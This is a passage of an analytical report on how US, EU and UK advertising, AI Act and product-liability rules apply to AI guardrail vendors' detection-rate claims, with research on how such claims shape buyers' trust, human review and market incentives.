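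At the end of September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). The agency's spokesperson declined to comment further, so it is unclear whether the FTC is examining the companies' claims about their safeguards. The investigation does not itself mean that the FTC has accused them of breaking the law.

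### Whether enforcement would discourage published figures

One objection to strict enforcement is that it could leave buyers with less information, because a precise figure is easier to disprove than a slogan. A cautious lawyer might advise a vendor to replace "92% detection, 2.3% false positives" with "advanced protection", which the FTC would probably treat as puffery. NeuralTrust published its results by language and type of attack, which gives an investigator far more to challenge than a slogan would. Small companies would also find it harder than Amazon to pay for testing and legal advice.

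The Pfizer factors already include the cost of producing evidence and the benefit of a truthful claim. A vendor that describes its test and claims no more than the result needs only that test as evidence. Workado may still advertise an accuracy figure if it has supporting evidence and describes that evidence to customers, which gives buyers more information than they had before.

Chris Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, argued in the Workado case that misleading claims make it harder for honest sellers to reach customers. A vendor that publishes a measured figure of 92% is at a disadvantage if a rival can advertise 99.8% without naming a test.

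Vendors have continued to publish figures since the Workado order. Lakera advertises 99.8% in its 2026 data sheet, and NeuralTrust published detailed results in July 2026. This is only weak evidence against the objection. No regulator is known to have acted against a guardrail vendor, so these companies may not yet feel much pressure.

The risk also depends on which claims regulators pursue, and they have challenged absolute promises as well as numbers. The IntelliVision case concerned the word "zero", and Evolv promised to detect weapons but gave no miss rate. A vendor would therefore not be safer if it dropped its percentages and promised to stop every attack.

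## European Union and United Kingdom rules on reliability claims

European and British advertising law gives individuals more protection than businesses, and businesses buy most guardrails. The EU's AI Act will also require some sellers to declare how accurate their systems are, and a new EU directive makes software companies liable for injuries that defective products cause.

### Advertising to consumers in the EU

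The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) governs what businesses tell consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. Few consumers buy a guardrail for a chatbot, but some buy a security app that includes an AI filter. The directive also covers a company's claims to consumers about its own service, such as a travel company telling travellers that its booking assistant "blocks 99% of attacks".

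An advertisement is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though every fact in it is correct. In either case, it must also be likely to change a consumer's decision, such as whether to buy. Sellers must not mislead consumers about, among other things, "the results and material features of tests". Advertising a true test result of 99% could therefore be unlawful if the test was run in a setting that no customer uses.

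A seller can also mislead by omitting, hiding or obscuring information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. Courts consider how much space the advertisement had and whether the seller provided the information elsewhere. A banner that links to a full test report is easier to defend than one for a product whose false-positive rate appears only in a manual.

The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Judges decide how such a person would typically react, and the directive does not treat this as a statistical question. If an advertisement targets a particular group, judges consider the average member of that group. The directive also allows exaggerations that are not meant to be taken literally, which would help a seller defend the phrase "Stop AI Attacks" more than a claim that states a percentage.

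National law determines who bears the burden of proof, but every member state must let its courts or authorities demand evidence for a factual claim where the case warrants it. Those courts or authorities may treat the claim as inaccurate if the seller's evidence is missing or inadequate. The directive does not specify when the seller must have obtained the evidence, so a good result obtained after the claim was made could still justify the claim, which it could not do under the American substantiation rule.

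Authorities can stop a misleading advertisement without proving that anyone lost money or that the seller was careless. Amendments in 2019 gave consumers individual remedies such as compensation. The amendments also require member states to set the maximum fine at 4% or more of a seller's turnover in the countries concerned when authorities act together across borders.

In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a consumer-law investigation into the Chinese developer DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could hallucinate. The authority closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law, after the company made binding commitments to improve its warnings. The case concerned an alleged omission, not an advertised reliability rate.

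### Advertising to businesses in the EU

The Misleading and Comparative Advertising Directive of 2006 covers sales between businesses, which the consumer directive does not. It prohibits advertising that is likely to deceive the people it reaches and thereby affect their economic behaviour or harm a competitor. Here too, courts or authorities can demand evidence for a factual claim.

Business buyers have less protection than consumers, mainly because the 2006 directive has no separate rule against omissions. A company that bought a filter without learning its false-positive rate would have to argue that the advertisement as a whole was deceptive. The directive also lacks a list of practices that are always unlawful, and businesses have no EU right to compensation like the one consumers have. A vendor can also argue, as in the United States, that security engineers know no filter is perfect.

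These rules are a minimum, and member states can give businesses more protection. Germany, for example, extends its rule on misleading omissions to business buyers. A web page that is lawful in one member state could therefore be unlawful in another.

Comparisons with competitors must meet the same conditions across the EU. The 2005 revision of these conditions required a comparison to be objective and to concern features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". NeuralTrust's claim to lead Amazon "at matched false-positive rates" would be hard to defend by that standard, because the rates in its own results did not match.

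### What the AI Act requires sellers to declare

The AI Act imposes its main product requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, which reproduces the legal text, such a system needs an appropriate level of accuracy, and its instructions for use must declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics. Article 13 adds that the instructions must describe the accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with known circumstances that could affect it. (The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.)

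The Act does not set a minimum rate or prescribe a metric, so a provider could declare only accuracy, which does not reveal the miss rate. *Recital 74*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, urges providers to present the figures "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements", but a recital does not create a duty by itself. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, attributes much of the difficulty to the Act's breadth, since the same provisions have to fit many technologies and uses.

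Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to manipulate them, but providers do not have to show that every attack fails. Where appropriate, they must take measures against inputs meant to make a model err, a description that fits prompt injection.

These duties apply to the instructions, not the advertising. But if a vendor declared a 92% detection rate in its instructions and advertised 99% for the same product, the instructions would be evidence against it in an advertising case.

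### When a guardrail falls under these duties

An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It can be a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party safety assessment. It can also have one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring.

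| Use of the guardrail | Likely status | Who must declare accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stops an AI system in a medical device from setting a dangerous dose | Safety component, so high-risk itself | Usually the device's manufacturer |
| Looks for hidden instructions in CVs, inside recruitment software | Component of a high-risk system | The provider of the recruitment software |
| Checks messages to the travel company's booking assistant | Not high-risk | Nobody |

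In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's online guidance includes software that supervises another system with a safety function. The medical filter qualifies because it is meant to prevent physical harm, but a filter that blocks rude answers or protects booking records has no such purpose.

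Prompt injection filters are harder to classify because their purpose is security. Recital 55 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes". But the recital covers critical infrastructure such as water supply, and McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the exclusion in the same context. An injection filter in a medical device could still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger patients.

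The omnibus moved machinery, including factory robots, to a part of Annex I where Articles 13 and 15 do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

In the recruitment example, the declared accuracy describes the whole system, not the filter. The vendor and the software's provider must sign an agreement on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty, though suppliers of free, open-source tools are generally exempt. If the filter itself rejected applications, the vendor would face more legal risk, because Annex III covers AI systems that filter job applications.

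A buyer can also turn an ordinary AI product into a high-risk system by changing its purpose. The buyer then becomes the provider, and the original seller must disclose known limitations and "failure modes" and allow access for testing. A seller can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out such a change in advance. Some guardrail vendors may therefore rule it out in their terms instead of preparing the disclosures.

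A filter that only applies rules written by people, such as a list of forbidden words, is generally not an AI system under the Act.

### Dates and missing standards

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Guardrail vendors therefore do not yet have to declare an accuracy figure under Article 15.

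Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether the frequent model updates that AWS and Check Point make would count as such a change.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the two European standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

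The first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, appeared in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers how a provider manages quality, not how to measure accuracy. The other harmonised standards were still in development that month. On 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the standards are written, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

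The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), nevertheless expects national authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark.

A European Union rule that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers AI systems that can produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. If such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, a provider may sell the system only with reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. The EU lists prompt guardrails and content filters among the possible measures.

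The omnibus explains "reliably prevent" in terms of probability, although the phrase sounds absolute. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. The provider must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them and correct reported misuse. "Demonstrably" implies evidence, so the maker of an image generator has reason to ask its filter's vendor for miss rates.

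### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. It excludes free, open-source software developed outside a business. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove negligence. Courts can presume some of these points when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

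Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. The travel company could not use it to recover stolen refunds, and a traveller could not claim merely because an attack exposed private details. A patient who received a dangerous dose after a filter failed could claim, and might sue the filter's vendor as the manufacturer of a defective component.

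Advertising can influence the level of safety people are entitled to expect, because courts consider how a company presents its product. A vendor that promised to stop every dangerous instruction would find it harder to argue that some misses were normal. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as a guardrail's is, the court must also take into account its failure to do so. A missed attack is not necessarily a defect, since the court weighs all the circumstances.

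Bold advertising can increase a vendor's liability more than careful advertising can reduce it. The test is how much safety the public at large may expect, and an injured patient has probably never seen the vendor's website. A warning that 1% of attacks get through does not make an unsafe product safe, and an "as is" clause cannot remove the vendor's liability to the injured person.

### United Kingdom rules

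The main British statute for consumers is the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair practices took effect in April 2025. They replaced regulations based on the EU directive and keep its main ideas, including misleading actions, misleading omissions and the average consumer. The larger change is that the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

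Business buyers depend on the Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008, which prohibit advertising that is likely to deceive traders and affect their economic behaviour, or to harm a competitor. Such advertising is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, although an advertiser that took all reasonable precautions has a defence. The regulations have no separate rule on omissions and give buyers no right to sue under them. A disappointed buyer would have to sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation, and the vendor's terms may limit both claims.

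The advertising industry's own code is stricter about evidence, requiring advertisers to hold documents that prove an objective claim before they publish it. The code protects business readers as well as consumers, and it covers companies' own websites. If the documents are inadequate, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) can rule that the claim is misleading. The ASA cannot impose fines, but it can tell the company to withdraw the advertisement, and it can publicise the ruling and refer persistent offenders to public enforcers.

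In 2019, the ASA ruled against a television advertisement for NordVPN, which sells encrypted internet connections. The advertisement showed a man on a train giving his personal details to strangers, to illustrate the risk of using public wifi. The ASA accepted that public networks carry some risk but found that the advertisement exaggerated it, because most websites already encrypt their traffic. It banned the advertisement in that form. The ruling concerned how large the threat was rather than how often the product worked, but a guardrail vendor could make the same mistake by overstating how exposed its customers are.

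### "Blocks 99% of attacks" under each set of rules

Suppose ShieldBot's maker tests a new version before launch. At the default setting, the new version blocks 1,980 of 2,000 published jailbreaks and 3% of ordinary messages. The maker then advertises that ShieldBot "blocks 99% of attacks", although it has not tested the product against prompt injections or adaptive attackers.

| Rules | Evidence required | Result for this advertisement |
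|---|---|---|
| EU, consumers | Proof of accuracy, if a court or authority asks | Probably misleading, because the test covers only jailbreaks |
| EU, businesses | The same, with some national differences | Same problem, but more room to argue about what experts understand |
| AI Act | Accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions, for high-risk systems only | No duty yet, and the advertisement itself is outside these provisions |
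| EU product liability | None before publication, but a court can order disclosure after an injury | The advertisement may raise the safety that people can expect |
| UK, consumers | Proof of accuracy, if an enforcer challenges the claim | Probably misleading |
| UK, businesses | Proof of accuracy, if the case reaches court | Probably misleading, with the same argument about experts |
| UK advertising code | Documents in hand before publication | The documents exist but do not support "attacks" |

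The problem is that many buyers would take "attacks" to include prompt injections, and the maker has no evidence about those. With 2,000 prompts, the test already has a margin of error of about half a percentage point, and adding more jailbreaks would not show how well ShieldBot catches injections. The maker would have to test injections too, and if ShieldBot caught only 70% of them, no single percentage would describe both results fairly.

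Leaving out the 3% false-positive rate matters most under the consumer rules on omissions, because a buyer may not want a filter that stops three in every hundred ordinary messages.

The maker could solve most of these problems without another test by advertising that "at its default setting, ShieldBot blocked 99% of 2,000 published jailbreaks and 3% of ordinary messages." Its existing records would support that claim under both countries' advertising rules. A recruitment company that built ShieldBot into its software would still have to measure its own system under the AI Act, because a filter's success against jailbreaks does not show how accurately the software assesses applicants.

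## How the wording of a claim changes buyers' trust and precautions

Advertising law depends on how buyers understand a claim such as "blocks 99% of attacks" and whether the claim affects their decisions. Researchers have tested both in experiments, but rarely with people who buy security software. Most participants were online workers, students or shoppers, and they judged things like speed dates and window advertisements.

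### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether people at 40 real speed dates wanted to see their date again. Each worker made a guess, saw a computer model's prediction and could then change the guess. Some workers got no information about the model's accuracy, while others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in an earlier test. The model's predictions were the same for everyone.

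In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), workers told that a model was 90% or 95% accurate generally followed it more often than those given a lower figure or none. Their final answers matched the model's about 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for workers given no figure. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer (η² = 0.061).

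Halfway through, the workers learned that the model had been right on 80% of the dates so far. The stated accuracy still had an effect afterward, but it explained only 1.4% of the variation in switching. In a second experiment, people who saw the model score 100% still followed it more if its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 60%. Among people who saw it score 55%, no such difference was detectable. A third experiment compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and the stated figure had an effect even after the model performed poorly.

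Stating a product's accuracy can increase trust even when the accuracy is low. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of deception detection, people trusted a machine's predictions more when they read that it was 50% accurate than when they read no figure. But *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) found that people discount an AI's advice if its stated accuracy is low enough. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person, and tried to pick the honest one. They could then switch to an AI adviser's guess. One adviser was right only 20% of the time, less often than random guessing. Participants who didn't know this did worse with the adviser than they had done alone, but those who saw the figure did not.

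People adjust their trust in a system only if they find out when it is wrong. In Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the chatbot's record made no reliable difference.

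Guardrail buyers hear about false positives through customer complaints, but they may not notice a missed attack for months. They are therefore likely to discover an understated false positive rate much sooner than an overstated detection rate.

A trial with labelled attacks would give buyers the missing feedback, but they may then rely too much on the results. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) repeated the speed-dating task and found that people gave too much weight to a model's accuracy over a small number of predictions. A buyer who sees a filter catch all 20 attacks in a trial may trust the filter more than the result justifies, especially if the vendor chose the attacks.

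### How readers understand "up to"

The FTC commissioned a study of "up to" claims while investigating window companies. In that study, *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim*, Hastak and Murphy (2012) showed homeowners in shopping malls one of three versions of a real advertisement. The first advertised windows "PROVEN TO SAVE UP TO 47%" on heating and cooling bills. The second left out "up to". The third kept "up to" and added a box at the bottom stating that the average owner saves about 25%.

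| Response | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%", average 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the advertisement promised 47%, without "up to" | 45.6% | 58.3% | 36.5% |
| Said it implied that half or more of users would save about 47% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| Personally believed that all or almost all users would save about 47% | 26.3% | 23.5% | 13.0% |
| Average estimate of users' savings | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

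"Up to" made no statistically significant difference to any of these answers. The gap in the first row narrowly missed significance, and each version had only about 115 respondents, so a modest effect may exist. But the last row gives little reason to think that "up to" lowers what people expect. The statement about the average halved the share who thought nearly everyone would save 47%, but it barely changed the average estimate. Only about a quarter of those who saw that version could recall what the box said.

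In the FTC's view, an advertiser that says "up to" should be able to show that consumers are likely to get the maximum result under normal circumstances. Amazon's claim that its filters block "up to 88%" of harmful content would be hard to defend by that standard if the filters reach 88% only in the best of many categories and settings. Amazon could reply that its customers read claims more carefully than ordinary shoppers do, but nobody appears to have tested this.

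About 61% of the respondents also believed the window company had done tests to support its claim. Hastak and Murphy put the share at 46% after correcting for people's tendency to say yes to almost any statement. The advertisement said "proven", so the result may not hold for a bare percentage like Lakera's 99.8%.

### Probability words and the appeal of certainty

A vendor that describes reliability with words like "very likely" leaves readers to supply their own numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews 24 studies on medical risks in which people put numbers on such words. "Very likely" averaged 84% and "rare" averaged 10%, with wide variation between people and between studies. Official scales put "very likely" higher, at 90–95% for the European Food Safety Authority and 90–100% for the UN's climate panel, according to *Dimensions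 of uncertainty communication*.

Context also changes the meaning, so these averages may not carry over to software. If a manual described false alarms as "rare", the travel company might take this to mean 10% and expect about 100,000 in a month with a million requests, while a vendor that meant 0.5% would expect about 5,000. Vendors can avoid the problem by printing the number beside the word. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this remedy with intelligence-style reports. It notes that people often ignore numerical translations supplied alongside a text.

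"Always" and "never" also appeal to buyers because people value a step from near-certainty to certainty more than an equal step elsewhere in probability. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the certainty effect in 1979. In one of their hypothetical choices, 80% of respondents preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both chances were a quarter as large, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

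A study closer to the guardrail case concerns insurance. In 1997, Peter Wakker, Richard Thaler and Tversky reported that people wanted more than 20% off the premium to accept a 1% risk that the insurer would not pay. If guardrail buyers think the same way, a seller gains far more by changing the claim from "99%" to "100%" than by improving the product from 98% to 99%. This only works on buyers who believe the claim, and a security engineer may well trust the seller less for making it.

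### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Sellers may fear that a margin of error makes them look unreliable. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. One group saw only the number, a second also saw a minimum and maximum, and a third read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

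The numerical range reduced trust in the number by 0.17 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The vague sentence reduced it by 0.75, a large effect. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 participants, enough to detect smaller differences. It found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source.

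These results suggest that ShieldBot's maker would lose little trust by printing "98%, with a margin of error of about half a point", and could lose more with a footnote that "performance may vary". But readers of official statistics are not choosing between competing suppliers, and a buyer might accept the margin of error and still prefer a rival that prints a higher number without one. Readers also interpret ranges differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies of health risks in which 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

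### From trust to fewer precautions

The main worry about absolute claims is that buyers will take fewer precautions. A company that believes its filter stops every attack has no reason to pay people to check an AI agent's work or to restrict what the agent can do. It may also skip other protections, such as a second filter.

Research on cars offers some support. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020) studied how small differences in marketing and training material affect drivers. Half of the 90 participants learned about a system called "AutonoDrive" from material that emphasised its capabilities. The other half learned about the same system under the name "DriveAssist", from material that emphasised its limits. Neither version left out important safety information. According to the foundation's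 summary, the two groups differed in their understanding of the system and their confidence in it, and many of these differences persisted or even grew after a drive. A short drive may reveal too few failures to correct the first impression.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A company could therefore formally require human review and still lose much of its benefit.

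Risk compensation is the theory that safety equipment makes people take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety standards had achieved nothing overall because drivers responded by driving more dangerously. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, reports that later work proved his results wrong.

Studies of bicycle helmets also conflict. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) had people wear an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a laboratory task, even though the helmet offered no protection in it. But *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* cites an analysis of crash data in which adjusting for possible risk compensation barely changed the helmets' benefit. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with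 Close Motor Vehicle Passing* also found "little to no evidence" for risk compensation.

The helmet studies are a poor guide to how buyers respond to AI guardrails. Cyclists who take more risks when wearing a helmet do so without much thought, whereas a manager who cuts human review makes a deliberate budget decision. That decision can be sensible if the filter is as good as the manager believes, so a wrong reliability figure may do more damage among managers than among cyclists.

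### Evidence from security professionals

No published experiment appears to have varied a guardrail's advertised reliability and measured how security buyers responded. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) comes fairly close. Its participants sorted real security alerts from false ones with an AI system's help, but the study varied how the system explained its advice rather than its advertised reliability. The rest of the evidence on guardrail buyers comes from surveys, interviews and observation.

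*Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (SecureWorld, 2026) reports on a survey of 202 IT and security leaders. In the survey, 94% were confident that their AI agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure this, which suggests overconfidence. The security vendor Cequence commissioned the survey, and the figures do not link this confidence to guardrail advertising.

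Other results suggest that security professionals are cautious about relying on AI. Only 14% let AI fix security problems without a human involved, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied analysts using an AI assistant in a security operations centre, where staff investigate alerts. The analysts distrusted the assistant's reports until they could check the evidence in screenshots, and they changed verdicts they disagreed with. But they were using an unofficial tool at their own risk, and the researchers wonder whether management approval would make them less careful. A vendor's guarantee might have a similar effect.

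Knowing about a risk does not always lead to precautions. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) recommended having language models look up documents before answering, to reduce made-up answers, but only one reported doing it. Some buyers cannot check a claim even if they want to. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), one interviewee said that even visiting a provider's data centre would not establish that it was secure, so their company had to trust the provider and could not give its own clients any assurance.

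In the Evolv case, a school's scanner allegedly missed a knife that somebody then used to stab a student. This is a documented example of an AI safety product failing a customer, but it would be an example of risk compensation only if the school had also dropped another precaution, such as bag searches, because it believed the advertising. Similarly, a missed attack proves that a guardrail's filter failed, but without records or testimony, it is conjecture that a slogan led the customer to remove other protections.

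### When human review is worth its cost

Suppose the travel company's assistant can issue refunds, and employees check each one before the money goes out. The checks cost $12,000 a month. The company expects 200 fraudulent requests a month, each worth $1,000 to the thief if it succeeds, and its filter blocks some of them. Employees catch 80% of those that the filter misses. (*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a paper on safety testing, uses the same 80% as an illustration of how many hazards an unaided person finds.)

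The review is worth its cost if it prevents more than $12,000 in losses. The losses it prevents equal 200 × the filter's miss rate × the loss per fraud × 80%. The table shows the result for frauds of $1,000 and $5,000.

| Miss rate the company believes | Frauds past the filter | Prevented at $1,000 each | Decision | Prevented at $5,000 each | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $0 | Drop review | $0 | Drop review |
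| 2% | 4 | $3,200 | Drop review | $16,000 | Keep review |
| 10% | 20 | $16,000 | Keep review | $80,000 | Keep review |

With $1,000 frauds, checking refunds is worthwhile only if the product misses more than 7.5% of attacks. A company would skip the checks whether it believed "stops every attack" or 98% detection, so the absolute claim would do no extra harm. With $5,000 frauds, the threshold falls to 1.5%, and the company would check refunds if it believed the 98% figure but not if it believed the absolute claim.

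A company that takes an absolute claim literally believes the miss rate is zero, so it expects no loss from missed fraud, however large each fraud might be. It would drop the review even if a single fraud could bankrupt it. If the seller honestly states a miss rate above zero, the company has to consider the size of the loss.

If the company drops the review because it believes the rate is zero, and the true rate is 10%, it loses $20,000 a month to frauds of $1,000 each. Keeping the review would have cost $16,000 a month, with $12,000 going to the checks and $4,000 to frauds that the employees also missed. The mistake costs $4,000 a month, or $68,000 if each fraud is $5,000.

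The claim can also make human review less effective, even if the company keeps it. Suppose the filter misses 10% of frauds, each fraud costs $1,000, and employees trust the filter so much that they catch only 40% of the frauds that reach them. The review then prevents $8,000 in losses a month, which is less than it costs. The company might conclude that human review is useless, when employees are just not checking closely enough.

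### The cost of too little trust

Distrust can also be expensive. If the company assumes a 10% miss rate when the true rate is 2%, it spends $12,000 a month to prevent $3,200 in losses from $1,000 frauds. That wastes $8,800, more than twice the cost of the opposite mistake with frauds of the same size. If it rejects the filter because no filter is perfect, all 200 frauds reach the employees, who miss 40. The company then loses $40,000 a month to fraud, compared with $4,000 even with the filter that misses 10%.

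People sometimes ignore useful advice. In a loan-approval study by He and colleagues, participants were told that an AI system was 75% accurate and given analogies to explain the figure. They still relied on the system less than its accuracy warranted, probably because they overestimated their own skill. A security team that is confident in its own judgement could likewise rely too little on a product with an honest but unimpressive detection rate.

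Fewer than 20% of the security chiefs surveyed by the consultancy BCG had adopted prompt-injection detection. Distrust of vendors' claims may be one reason, but cost, unfamiliarity or a lack of AI agents to protect would explain the low adoption equally well.

Warnings can make people more careful without putting them off. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that points out risks while people use a chatbot, and 38 of 45 participants said they had become more cautious but still found AI useful. The evidence for general disclaimers is weaker. In a 400-person experiment reported in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a permanent disclaimer reduced excessive reliance in some conditions but generally did not help people rely on the AI at the right times. A guardrail vendor would probably help its customers more by naming the kinds of attack its product misses than by repeating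 that no product is perfect.

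## Why buyers struggle to check claims, and what would make claims checkable

A company deciding whether it can drop human review needs to know its filter's true miss rate, but often has only the seller's claim to rely on. Economists have studied this problem since 1970, when "The Market for 'Lemons'", a paper about used cars, explained how good products can be driven off the market when sellers know more about quality than buyers do.

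### The market for lemons

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a market in which car owners know whether their cars are bad ("lemons") but buyers do not. Buyers therefore offer the same price for good and bad cars. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls and buyers offer even less.

In Akerlof's formal example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price p, owners offer only cars that are worth p or less to them, so the average quality on offer is p/2. The average car is then worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer. That is always less than the price, so nobody trades, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

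A guardrail vendor can choose how good its product is, unlike someone selling a used car. Suppose two kinds of vendor advertise the same detection rate.

| Per customer and year | Careful vendor | Careless vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised detection rate | 98% | 98% |
| True miss rate | 2% | 20% |
| Value to a buyer who knows the miss rate | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Vendor's cost | $70,000 | $20,000 |

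If half the filters on the market are of each kind, buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $70,000. At that price, the careful vendor earns nothing and the careless one earns $50,000, so the careful vendor would make more money by cutting its testing and keeping its advertisement. As vendors do this, the average value falls, and the price falls towards $40,000. Akerlof counts the loss of honest trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose. In this example, the lost trade is in the better filter, which nobody sells any more even though buyers would pay more than it costs to produce.

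### Whether security sellers know the quality themselves

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Ross Anderson, 2001) uses Akerlof's argument to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. Anderson added that the people who choose a product are often not the ones who suffer when it fails, and that managers buy from big names, even when they know the product is poor, because this makes them less likely to lose their jobs after an attack. In *Entries Tagged "economics of security"*, Schneier applied Akerlof's argument to the Secustick, a USB stick sold as secure that did not encrypt its data and had an easily bypassed password check.

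Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, agrees that buyers lack information but argues that sellers don't necessarily have it either. Anyone can check that a burglar alarm beeps, for example, but not that it prevents burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it would not prove this, because the next burglar will look for different gaps. Grigg concludes that sellers are guessing too, and that buyers and sellers herd around "best practices" that protect them from blame. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal. According to TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), Anderson had already conceded part of the point in a paper with Tyler Moore, where they wrote that security can be worse than a market for lemons because the vendor may not know the quality either.

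Both views apply to guardrails, but to different facts. A vendor knows which test produced its 99.8%, at which threshold, and what the training data contained, and it could publish all of this now. It may not know how well its filter would perform against an adaptive attacker in a customer's own system. The developers whose defences failed in *The Attacker Moves Second* probably believed their own good results. Disclosure rules would help buyers get the test details, but somebody would have to pay for new tests to measure how filters perform against adaptive attackers.

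### What security buyers report

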